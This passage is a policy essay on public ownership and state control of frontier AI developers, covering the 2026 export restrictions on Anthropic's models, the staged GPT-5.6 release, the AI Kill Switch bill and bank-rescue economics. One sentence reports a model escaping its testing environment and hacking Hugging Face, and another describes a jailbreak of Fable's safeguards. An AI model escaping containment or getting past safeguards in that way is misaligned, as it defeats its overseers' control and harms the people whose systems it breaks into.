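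That last claim is too strong, because public money also has a cost. In the water example, suppose investors have put £30 million into the network and earn 6% on it, or £1.8 million of the company's £4 million annual cost. A government that borrowed the same money at 4% would pay £1.2 million and save each home £60 a year. The saving would disappear if the company's other costs rose by £600,000 a year under public management. Taxpayers would also carry the risk that investors carry now. Whether public ownership saves money therefore depends on how well the public body runs the service.

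McGaughey points out that technology changes which services are open to competition. Coal power needed mines and huge plants, but almost anyone can now put up solar panels, so generating electricity has become accessible while the grid has not. Online platforms began in open competition, but their users eventually found it hard to leave.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly because training costs a great deal and serving one more user costs very little. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead when they wrote, but several rivals caught up within about a year. A water network lasts for decades, whereas a leading AI developer has to keep paying for training or it soon loses its lead.

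### Failed AI companies as national laboratories

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the US government should take over the two developers if investors give up on them. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wants the public to own stock in AI companies while it is still valuable.

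The case for public ownership begins with AI companies' poor prospects for profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months as newer ones appear, so its owner has little time to earn the money back. The best models perform so similarly that they are "basically commodities", which pushes prices down. The price index for language models in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Open-source and Chinese competitors, only months behind, give similar models away. Business customers are learning to use less, and some models run on a customer's own machines, which makes the companies' spending on data centres look doubtful.

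The products can be useful even if they earn shareholders almost nothing, because strong competition can pass nearly all of their value to users. Schneier and Sanders point to the rapid growth in use and expect that many people would miss the companies if they vanished. They conclude that a private company may be the wrong kind of organization for the work.

Schneier and Sanders would split each developer in two. The people who design models and products would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, which already manages $200 billion of research spending. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution and strict rules to balance customers' charges against the cost of new equipment. The public laboratories would open up their models, refuse advertising and train only on properly licensed data. They would aim to build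 useful AI rather than AI that could replace people, and would save money and energy by ending competing training runs. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and pay would follow civil service scales. Schneier and Sanders also consider turning the companies into non-profits or university research centres, but prefer public agencies.

Shareholders would lose out, as they did at Continental Illinois, though the government always meant to sell that bank again. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that any public bailout of the industry should end in public ownership. Investors had not given up when Schneier and Sanders wrote. Both companies had filed in June to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

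If the trigger were met, the commodity argument would weaken the proposal. When several companies sell nearly the same thing and others give it away, users lose very little if one goes bankrupt. Most would switch, much as toy buyers went to Walmart. Several commenters on the essay at Schneier's blog raised related objections. One expected someone to buy the failed company's pieces, and another pointed out that people can already run models on their own computers.

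The case for public ownership is stronger if the whole industry fails together. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training and compete until prices cover only the cost of running the models. Each loses $10 billion a year, and eventually their investors stop funding them. The existing models would keep working, but nobody would train better ones. A government that wanted better models could fund a single training program for $10 billion a year, compared with the $40 billion the four companies spent together. This is natural-monopoly reasoning applied to research. It is a good argument for public funding of training, but the government could provide that funding without taking over the failed companies.

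A takeover might also secure less than it seems to, because researchers are much of what makes the companies valuable, and Schneier and Sanders accept that well-paid researchers might leave. Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, thinks that government cannot solve its shortage of experts just by spending more. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), he writes that it would need competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that suits its best people. Lockwood's own examples suggest a partial solution. A contractor runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, so a national laboratory does not have to put its scientists on civil service pay.

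### A public model as a spare supplier

Governments can also build a public alternative without waiting for a company to fail. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, Schneier and Sanders give the example of Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and federal money. It has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Schneier and Sanders estimated that it was perhaps a hundredth of the size of the largest commercial models and a year or two behind them, but judged it adequate for most uses. Anyone may use it and build on it, and data centres in Switzerland, Australia, Germany and Singapore host it.

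Apertus shows that a state can produce a working model for a small fraction of what companies spend, but it is less informative about whether people will choose to use one. Tan and colleagues, writing shortly before its release, described publicly funded models as "not actually being used". They argued that national laboratories lack product skills and risk capital, and that spending $30 million on a model is not enough to compete with the leading developers. They want medium-sized countries to pool their efforts in one company, as European governments did with Airbus, and to sell the resulting models as products.

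A rarely used public model might still matter in an emergency. If a hospital's supplier went offline, a model two years behind could keep some of the hospital's services running, provided the hospital had tested it beforehand and enough computers were free to run it. Keeping enough computers free is expensive, because a spare that can serve ten hospitals does not help much if a thousand need it on the same day. The government would be paying to make the company everyone depends on easier to replace, by owning a competitor instead of the company itself.

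### Many makers, few gateways

Commodification weakens the case for public control of any one maker of a product, because customers can leave a firm that fails or overcharges. They can only switch if rivals have spare capacity, and carmakers found little of it when Nexperia's chips stopped arriving.

Commodification can also strengthen the case for controlling whoever delivers the product. Chicago's grain trade sorted wheat into grades, mixed different owners' grain in the same bins and gave each owner a receipt for the quantity and grade they had delivered. Wheat became a near-perfect commodity and no single farmer mattered to the supply, but all the wheat had to pass through elevators that nine firms controlled.

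AI could develop the same way. A model that anyone can download still has to run on someone's hardware. Tan and colleagues think the cost of running open models at scale tends to concentrate market power in the largest cloud companies. If models became interchangeable while three or four firms owned most of the data centres, it would make more sense to regulate the data centres than the developers.

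| Situation | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Many makers with spare capacity, many routes to the customer | Toys | Neither ownership nor special rules |
| Many makers without spare capacity | Standard chips | Neither; stockpiles and second suppliers help more |
| Many makers selling below cost | New York milk in 1933 | Temporary price rules or subsidies |
| Many makers, a few gateways | Chicago grain elevators | Price caps and a duty to serve everyone |
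| One network that nobody can sensibly duplicate, in a condition that is hard to check | Water pipes | Public ownership, or very close regulation |

Grain elevators and water pipes both leave customers with little choice, but rules for an elevator are much easier to write. A price cap and a duty to accept everyone's grain cover most of what a farmer needs, and he can tell when the owner breaks either rule. A water company can save money by neglecting its pipes for ten years before they burst, and a regulator would struggle to specify the right amount of maintenance in advance. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny wrote that the case for government provision grows with the damage that hidden cost-cutting can do. They thought such cases rare, but their theory supports McGaughey's conclusion about water better than his own point about profit does.

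Data centres look more like elevators than pipes, since customers can measure price, speed and outages themselves. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes requiring the owners of AI infrastructure to serve all customers without favouritism or price discrimination. Lockwood objects to this because a utility is tied to its local customers while AI companies compete worldwide, so strict rules in one country may simply help firms in another.

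Full utility treatment also has a financial problem. Tan and colleagues suggest letting a public AI utility earn a regulated return on its computing clusters and write investments off over two or three years, because models age so quickly. Before any return, a utility would need to collect $250 million a year from customers to recover a $10 billion investment over 40 years, but about $3.3 billion a year to recover it over three. Unlike water customers, AI customers can switch to a cheaper model before the utility recovers its investment, and commodification makes switching easier.

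The models are harder to check than the data centres. A developer could tune its model to favour an advertiser's products, and few users would notice. This risk is a better reason for public ownership than the commodity argument, though a public competitor such as Apertus would give worried customers an alternative without nationalisation. A public competitor would not protect them from a private model that helped someone attack the power grid, because they would lose their electricity whichever model they used.

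## The case for public control of dangerous capabilities

Capital buffers and public competitors would do little to help a family if a hacker used an AI model to cut off its electricity. Some people conclude that harmful operation is the most important kind of failure, and that governments should control a product based on what it can do, even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

Suppose one AI model writes advertisements for 50 million people, and each year one user in 10,000 uses it to defraud somebody of £500. The fraud costs £2.5 million a year. A second model has only 40 users, all of them testers, but it could help one of them shut down a regional power grid at a cost of £2 billion. If each tester has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing that, or of losing a password to someone who does, the expected damage is £80 million a year. A supervisor who chose which models to examine by counting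 dependent customers would overlook the second model, even though its expected damage is far higher.

The two dangers also develop at different speeds. Hospitals take years to build a supplier into their work, which gives a supervisor time to notice. A dangerous capability can appear at the end of a training run, however many paying customers the company has. In July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu's office described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

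### The nuclear comparison

In a May 2026 article, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the IMF, compared advanced AI to nuclear technology. As The Business Times summarises it, nuclear technology is "dual-use" because it can supply clean power and be used to build weapons of mass destruction. States therefore control it and have signed treaties to stop it spreading. Baig and Annett think advanced AI carries a comparable risk, because people could use it to disrupt banks, power grids and water systems or to design a lethal pathogen. They want governments to nationalise parts of the industry. Introducing *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS podcast episode about the article, Baig mentioned a large public shareholding as a lesser alternative to nationalisation.

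The comparison supports public control more clearly than public ownership. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies own many American nuclear power stations and run them under federal licences.

The columnist Vikram Khanna, who rejects state ownership for nearly all of the AI industry, replied in The Straits Times that the comparison fails because uranium is a physical substance, and a state can fence and inspect a reactor. AI, he argued, is code and know-how that has already spread through universities, open repositories and millions of laptops.

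He is right about models that developers have published, because no government can recall copies that anyone could download. Software controls also have a poor record. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus's reminder that American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s generally failed. But a competent programmer can write encryption software from a published description, while building a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power.

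The most capable models are easier to control than Khanna's reply implies. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, on computers they control, and customers use the model over the internet. The companies can therefore cut off access faster than any inspector could collect uranium. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, and by the end of the night the company had switched off two models for every customer in the world.

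Copying also makes it more important to guard a model before it leaks. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing the remaining stock, but this kind of check doesn't work for a copied model because the original is still there. After a single theft, the thief can make as many more copies as he likes.

Even perfect security would only give a temporary lead, since rivals tend to reach the same capability later and some of them publish their models. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's maintainers can fix 100 a month. If defenders have the model for one month before attackers get anything similar, 900 flaws remain. Ten months would be enough to fix them all. Control therefore helps a lot when the nearest uncontrolled rival is ten months behind and very little when it is two weeks behind.

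Khanna accepts the comparison for the few most capable models and thinks the state must "hold the keys" to any system capable of a meltdown. He disagrees with Baig and Annett more about ownership than about control.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He says that people also use his chips for video games, logistics and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips. His point is fair about chips, but weaker as a defence of a particular model that can break into networks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also opposes the comparison, on diplomatic grounds. It argues that officials in Beijing who already assume that American developers and the American government work together may take nuclear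 language as a sign that Washington is building a weapon, and respond by tightening control over their own developers.

### When a developer withholds its own model

The Cairo Review essay also argues from what developers have done. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. According to the essay, a developer that does this concedes the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. OpenAI has made a similar concession in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of capability in hacking, in biology and chemistry, or in improving AI itself.

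A company that withholds a product admits that somebody must decide when the product is safe to release, but not that a government would decide better. The case for state control also depends on the externality argument and on the fact that even a careful company cannot stop a less careful rival from releasing an equally dangerous model soon after.

Anthropic accepts most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts.

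If a government relies on developers' warnings and restricts whichever company talks most openly about danger, other companies will say less. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," Girnus said of Anthropic. If the government tested every powerful model itself, keeping quiet would no longer help a company avoid restrictions.

Public control also gives the government more say over how the capability is used, and governments can cause harm with it too. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a decision that Kahn says Anthropic is challenging in court. Reports emerged in June that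 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review expects a state that finds a model indispensable to become less willing to accept a private company's veto. Anyone who favours public control because AI is a weapon has to explain what would stop the government from using AI as a weapon.

### How Washington intervened in 2026

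On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, and the government helps to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

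An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the invented example of 1,000 software flaws, maintainers working alongside the government could fix about 300 in 90 days, 100 in 30 days and fewer than 50 in 14 days. They would fix more during any further period in which only trusted partners had the model.

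Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep users from its hacking abilities. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could have access to the models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

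Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reason. Officials had told the company about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, it consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Press reports traced the warning to Amazon's cloud business, according to the Cairo Review. The government did not publish its evidence, so the public heard only Anthropic's side of the technical dispute.

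Export law was poorly suited to this danger. It restricts products based on who receives them, so the letter barred a British hospital from using Fable but would not have barred an American criminal. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether officials meant to punish Anthropic or were being extremely hawkish about national security. He pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China.

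Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos, according to Hiru News. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed and that customers had to get government clearance first.

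Both restrictions ended after private talks. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic letter. He cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had promised, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described.

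OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that companies do not need one. However, some customers had waited nearly two weeks for clearance and may have thought it was required.

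The public could read who makes decisions under the executive order, how long the government may keep a model to itself, and that no licence is required, but not the tests or the score at which a model becomes "covered". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that secrecy gives officials some freedom to widen or narrow the review without public notice. In the Anthropic case, the public learned that the company needed a licence and later received a short explanation for dropping the requirement, but did not learn the original concern or see the evaluation that settled it. In the OpenAI case, officials had not finished writing the standards when they made the request.

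Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a published hacking test would show attackers which skills matter and developers how to score just below the limit. But they could keep the test questions classified and still announce which models they had restricted, under what legal power, and for what general kind of danger. Without a public reason, a company has little to appeal against, and its customers cannot tell whether to expect another restriction next month.

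The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), who cite them in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare such improvised measures to hasty software patches that make every later repair harder. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) thinks that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government believed the improvised approach was working, and proposes replacing it with a federally supervised industry body.

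A public rule can also be too weak. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that set the bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. The company has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Ackerman complains that Anthropic would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

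### The AI Kill Switch bill

Some members of Congress want a power designed specifically to stop dangerous AI systems. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or a shutdown if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face incident and to the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic.

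The bill would let officials act on the danger, whatever the user's nationality, and match their response to it. Its effect would depend on how it defines "catastrophic harm", which the sponsors did not explain when they announced the bill. It would also depend on whether the developer runs the model itself, because a kill switch can shut off a model that customers reach over the internet but not a copy that someone has already downloaded.

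The switch also becomes harder to use as a model becomes more integrated. Anthropic said it had to recall Fable from a market of hundreds of millions of people, but its older Claude models kept working, so most of those customers had an alternative. If hospitals had built their emergency care around the newest model alone, an official deciding whether to stop it would have had to weigh possible deaths from an attack against likely deaths from the shutdown. Governments can therefore control a dangerous model most easily before many people rely on it, when its developer would still count as unimportant under a test based on dependence.

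### Soft nationalization

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers predicted much of this and called it "soft nationalization". They disagreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expected the US government to merge the leading developers into one state project like the Manhattan Project. The researchers thought seizure was unlikely because the companies were too large, their AI work was too entangled with their other businesses, and policymakers would not want to lose the benefits of competition. They expected Washington to add controls one at a time as its security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They listed thirteen groups of measures, several of which resemble what happened or what politicians proposed.

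| Measure on the 2024 list | Nearest event by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early government access to models | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| Barring categories of foreign customers | The letter to Anthropic, withdrawn after 18 days |
| Government approval of customers | The limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| An off switch in the hands of a federal agency | The AI Kill Switch bill |
| A minority public shareholding | The stake in Intel; talk of stakes in AI developers |

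On the last of these, Kalash notes reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its shares.

The forecast was right that the government would use export rules and informal pressure before ownership, but it was less accurate about timing and motive. Its three illustrative scenarios were set in 2027, 2029 and 2035, and began with the poaching of researchers by foreign governments, Chinese drone swarms, and a biotech company that could design viruses. The actual trigger, in 2026, was the hacking ability of an ordinary commercial product. The forecast also predicted that Washington would avoid holding back American AI unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same, but officials forced a leading American model off the market without such an agreement. Finally, it described pressure that would keep building, but both 2026 restrictions were gone within three weeks.

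A list of thirteen groups of measures is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any government action would match something on it. Readers objected at the time that routine monitoring should not count as nationalisation of any kind. Kalash uses an equally broad definition, which includes subsidies and dependence on government contracts, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. Under that definition, most arms makers would also count as nationalised. None of the American measures of 2026 gave the state control of an AI company through its shares or assets.

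The Cairo Review offers a prediction that would be easier to check. It expects control to pass through three stages before ownership becomes a serious option. First the government gets to see what developers are doing, then it makes some releases conditional on its permission, and finally it builds the developers into defence and intelligence work. Washington reached the second stage for a few weeks in June and July and then stepped back, while the Pentagon and intelligence agencies were already using the models. The essay names four events that could push the government further:

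- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold
- a major training run that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on the models
- a Chinese breakthrough

According to the essay, China is further from formally seizing its AI developers than many Americans assume, because Beijing can already steer them through model registration, state purchasing and access to computing power.

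Each American intervention also makes American models less attractive abroad. A foreign company that lost Fable overnight has a reason to prefer a Chinese model that it can download and run itself, because Washington cannot switch it off. If enough customers switch, the US government will have firmer control over a smaller share of the world's AI.

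## The case against special status and public ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also expects government control to weaken American AI against foreign rivals, but his main objection is that it would stop people finding out which ideas work. He describes a market as a process of discovery in which many firms try different things, most fail, and customers decide which ones succeed. A few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies, so officials could hardly have picked them in advance. A government that part-owned the industry would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow.

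Suppose there are ten ideas for making a model cheaper to run, each with a 10% chance of working. If ten firms try one each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. A national laboratory that funds only its managers' two favourites has a 19% chance, unless the managers are unusually good at picking ideas that work. The argument is weaker if the firms all train similar models in similar ways, which is the waste that Schneier and Sanders want a public laboratory to end.

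In a July 2026 article, Vikram Khanna thinks the case for nationalisation depends on which of three layers of the AI industry a government would take over. He accepts state control of the most capable models. He sees chips, power and data centres as a supply problem, which Taiwan can manage through export controls and testing standards without owning its chipmaker TSMC. In his view, the case for state control is weakest for the thousands of small companies that build products on other firms' models, because they depend most on speed and trial and error. He would have the state act as a referee and set up "sandboxes" where companies can test new tools.

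Khanna expects state ownership, even of the most capable models, to make AI safer but also less capable and slower to develop. Someone who fears the next model's hacking ability might welcome the delay, but it would protect people much less if private or foreign developers did not slow down too.

### How regulators come to protect companies

Thierer doubts that a regulator would stay neutral. He relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who explained in 1971 how utility regulators can end up on the companies' side without bribery. A commission that has to keep a service running depends on the companies that provide it, so it protects their financial health and prefers firms it already controls to competition it cannot plan. In time, Kahn wrote, it comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies".

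In the late 1970s President Carter put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to do so.

The same thing could happen to a supervisor whose job was to keep a designated AI developer's service available to hospitals. If a start-up offered an equally good model at half the price, hospitals would benefit from switching, but the developer would lose revenue and move closer to failure. The supervisor would then have a reason to delay the start-up with an extra safety review.

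Rules can protect large firms even when officials apply them equally. If compliance costs £20 million a year, a developer with 20 million customers pays £1 per customer, while a rival with 200,000 pays £100.

Designation avoids that problem when only the designated firms carry the extra duties, and the evidence from banking is mildly reassuring. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) found that systemically important banks had lost market share at home and become less profitable relative to other banks. The Board had helped to design the reforms it was assessing, but protected firms would normally gain market share and become more profitable. Kahn's remedy also left safety regulation in place. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled prices and entry, and after its abolition the Federal Aviation Administration went on regulating safety.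 A supervisor who checks backup systems but cannot keep out competitors can do less to benefit the firms it inspects.

Thierer also fears for free speech. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about President Trump. Thierer expects officials with stakes in AI companies to put similar pressure on what models tell people. Such pressure would be harder to notice than a cancelled television show, because each user sees only their own conversation.

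However, Carr could threaten the stations through the government's power over their licences, without the government owning them. His conduct is therefore an argument against giving officials broad discretion, whether through shares, licences or a vaguely worded kill switch. Narrow oversight carries much less of this risk. For example, DORA's supervisors can examine how a cloud provider recovers from an outage, but the law gives them no say over what the provider's customers publish.

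Thierer suggests replacing public ownership with broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A tax can raise public money as effectively as a shareholding can. General rules are less suited to dealing with customers' dependence on a company, because a law requiring every developer to rehearse transferring its customers to another provider would burden hundreds of start-ups that nobody relies on.

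### How an expected rescue makes borrowing cheaper

Even an impartial supervisor's list of important firms could reassure lenders too much, because lenders are usually the ones who gain from a rescue. Duffie (2020) notes in *Still Too Big to Fail?* that the bailouts of 2008 and 2009 generally wiped out shareholders but repaid creditors in full.

Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, use a formula for the value of an expected rescue. If lenders expect no rescue, they charge extra interest equal to the chance that the firm defaults times the share of their money they would lose. If they think the government might repay them, they multiply that result by the chance that it will not.

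Suppose a company has £10 billion of debt and a 2% chance of failing each year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it failed. The lenders need 1.2% in extra interest, or £120 million a year, to cover the risk. If they believe that the government would repay them in three out of four failures, they need only £30 million, and the company saves £90 million a year. An equally risky rival with the same debt that nobody expects the government to save still pays £120 million.

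Now suppose the company could earn another £60 million a year from a plan that doubled its chance of failure to 4%.

| What lenders expect | Extra interest at 2% risk | Extra interest at 4% risk | Cost of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | £120 million | £240 million | £120 million |
| Rescue in three failures out of four | £30 million | £60 million | £30 million |

The plan would lose £60 million a year without an expected rescue, so the company would reject it. An expected rescue creates moral hazard by turning that loss into a gain of £30 million a year, before counting what the owners would lose if the company failed.

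Regulators require the largest banks to issue cancellable bonds to prevent this. The lenders in the example would lose £6 billion in a failure. If the company had to raise £6 billion of its debt by selling such bonds, the bondholders would take the whole loss, and the service could carry on under new owners without public money. Because they would lose everything in a failure, the bondholders would charge an extra 2% interest, or £120 million a year. The company's discount would disappear, provided investors believed that the authorities would cancel the bonds.

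### Whether the discount shrank after 2010

The discount fell from its crisis peak, but probably not below its level before the crisis. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares the returns that shareholders require from systemically important banks with those they require from other large banks. By this measure, the advantage was 1.57 percentage points a year before the crisis, 2.37 between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37 afterwards. It fell in Europe and the United States but not in Asia. Other things changed in the same years, so the reforms may not explain the whole fall.

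The Financial Stability Board found a similar pattern using several methods, although studies of bond yields gave inconsistent results. It also found that the advantage tended to rise again during the pandemic, when investors had more reason to think about rescues.

The American evidence is more encouraging. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, used market prices to estimate how likely investors thought the government was to let a failing giant bank's creditors take losses. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the estimated chance for six banks was about 5% before the crisis. Afterwards it rose to about 10% and eventually to as much as 20%, averaging roughly 13%.

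Investors therefore still considered a rescue about 87% likely. But the chance of no rescue, which would expose lenders to losses, had risen from 5% to 13%, or 2.6 times its earlier level. By the formula above, this should raise the extra interest on equally risky debt by 160%. Berndt and colleagues estimate that the banks' wholesale borrowing costs did rise by about 170% after allowing for insolvency risk. Some of the change may reflect the collapse of Lehman Brothers, which showed creditors that the government might refuse to help, rather than the rules that followed.

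None of these figures isolates the effect of an official label, but Deen and Dimitrov come closer. They studied 32 large European banks from 2008 to 2024, using the price of insurance against each bank's default. Banks on the global list appeared to borrow more cheaply, but mainly because most were based in countries with strong public finances. After accounting for those finances and the banks' own health, Deen and Dimitrov found no measurable discount from the global label.

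Banks with assets worth more than half of their home country's GDP could borrow more cheaply. Their interest premium was about 30% lower than that of comparable banks, a difference of roughly 0.35 percentage points a year, and the advantage lasted through 2024. It shrank when investors worried about the home government's debts, as one would expect if investors were judging whether the government could afford a rescue.

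This suggests that lenders pay more attention to what a collapse would do to a country than to the global list. If so, abolishing the list would remove the safeguards but leave much of the guarantee in place. However, even the banks that were not on the global list were officially important at home, so the study compares one label with another and cannot show what happens when a government first labels a firm important.

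### What investors learned from Credit Suisse

The sale of Credit Suisse to UBS in March 2023 tested these rules. The order to begin Credit Suisse's wind-down plan was ready to sign. It would have cancelled the shares and the riskiest bonds, and turned the next layer of bonds into new shares. The Swiss government doubted that this would restore confidence by Monday morning. It wrote off about 16 billion francs of the riskiest bonds, but it spared the next layer and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on Credit Suisse's assets.

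Di Stefano, Lengwiler and Rishabh (2026), in *The Credibility of Bail-In*, followed the bonds of 94 European banks over the next year. In the eurozone, the extra interest on the kind of bonds that Switzerland had spared fell by about 13%. Investors seem to have decided that governments were less likely to make them bear a failed bank's losses, rather than that banks were less likely to fail, since the rate on safer bonds barely moved. Investors also became less watchful. The spared kind of bond reacted about a third less to banks' earnings announcements, and the safer bonds reacted about half as much as before.

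The Niskanen Center's *bailouts forever* criticises regulators for not expecting a panic, since investors naturally stop trusting a bank in serious trouble. An AI developer has no depositors who could withdraw their money in a weekend, but turning its debt into shares would not bring in new money, and a developer that spends more than it earns would still have to pay for computers and staff the next month. A wind-down plan would therefore need cash set aside. If it cost £5 million a month to run the models that hospitals use, and hospitals needed six months to switch, the developer would have to keep £30 million out of its creditors' reach.

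### The argument over an AI bailout

Many American politicians want to rule out a rescue and see no need for a list. The debate began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's borrowing. She retracted the remark within a day, according to Quartz. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no bailout because America had at least five major developers of frontier models. "If one fails, others will take its place," he said. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would neither need nor seek a bailout.

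Weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth, and that a reversal would risk a recession. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats this as a hint that the industry may want help. Sacks's later statement is consistent with his earlier one, because rivals can replace one failed developer but not the spending lost if the whole industry stops building.

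Matthew Scherer, who wrote the institute's report, expects AI companies to claim that they are too important to lose and that their troubles are not their fault. He argues that the industry is not vital to the economy or to national strategy, that its collapse would not spread like a banking panic, and that the government could help the victims in better ways. His point about strategy has weakened the most, since American intelligence was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model by June 2026. Even so, a government that needs a technology does not necessarily need a particular company's shareholders and lenders.

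Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, made this argument in the Wall Street Journal in November 2026. He wrote in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that AI would attract nearly $1 trillion of investment that year, much of it through complicated structures that hide who bears the risk. He wants Congress to tell investors now that taxpayers will not cover their losses, and regulators to reduce the risks before a crisis. According to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026), he plans a Senate resolution to that effect.

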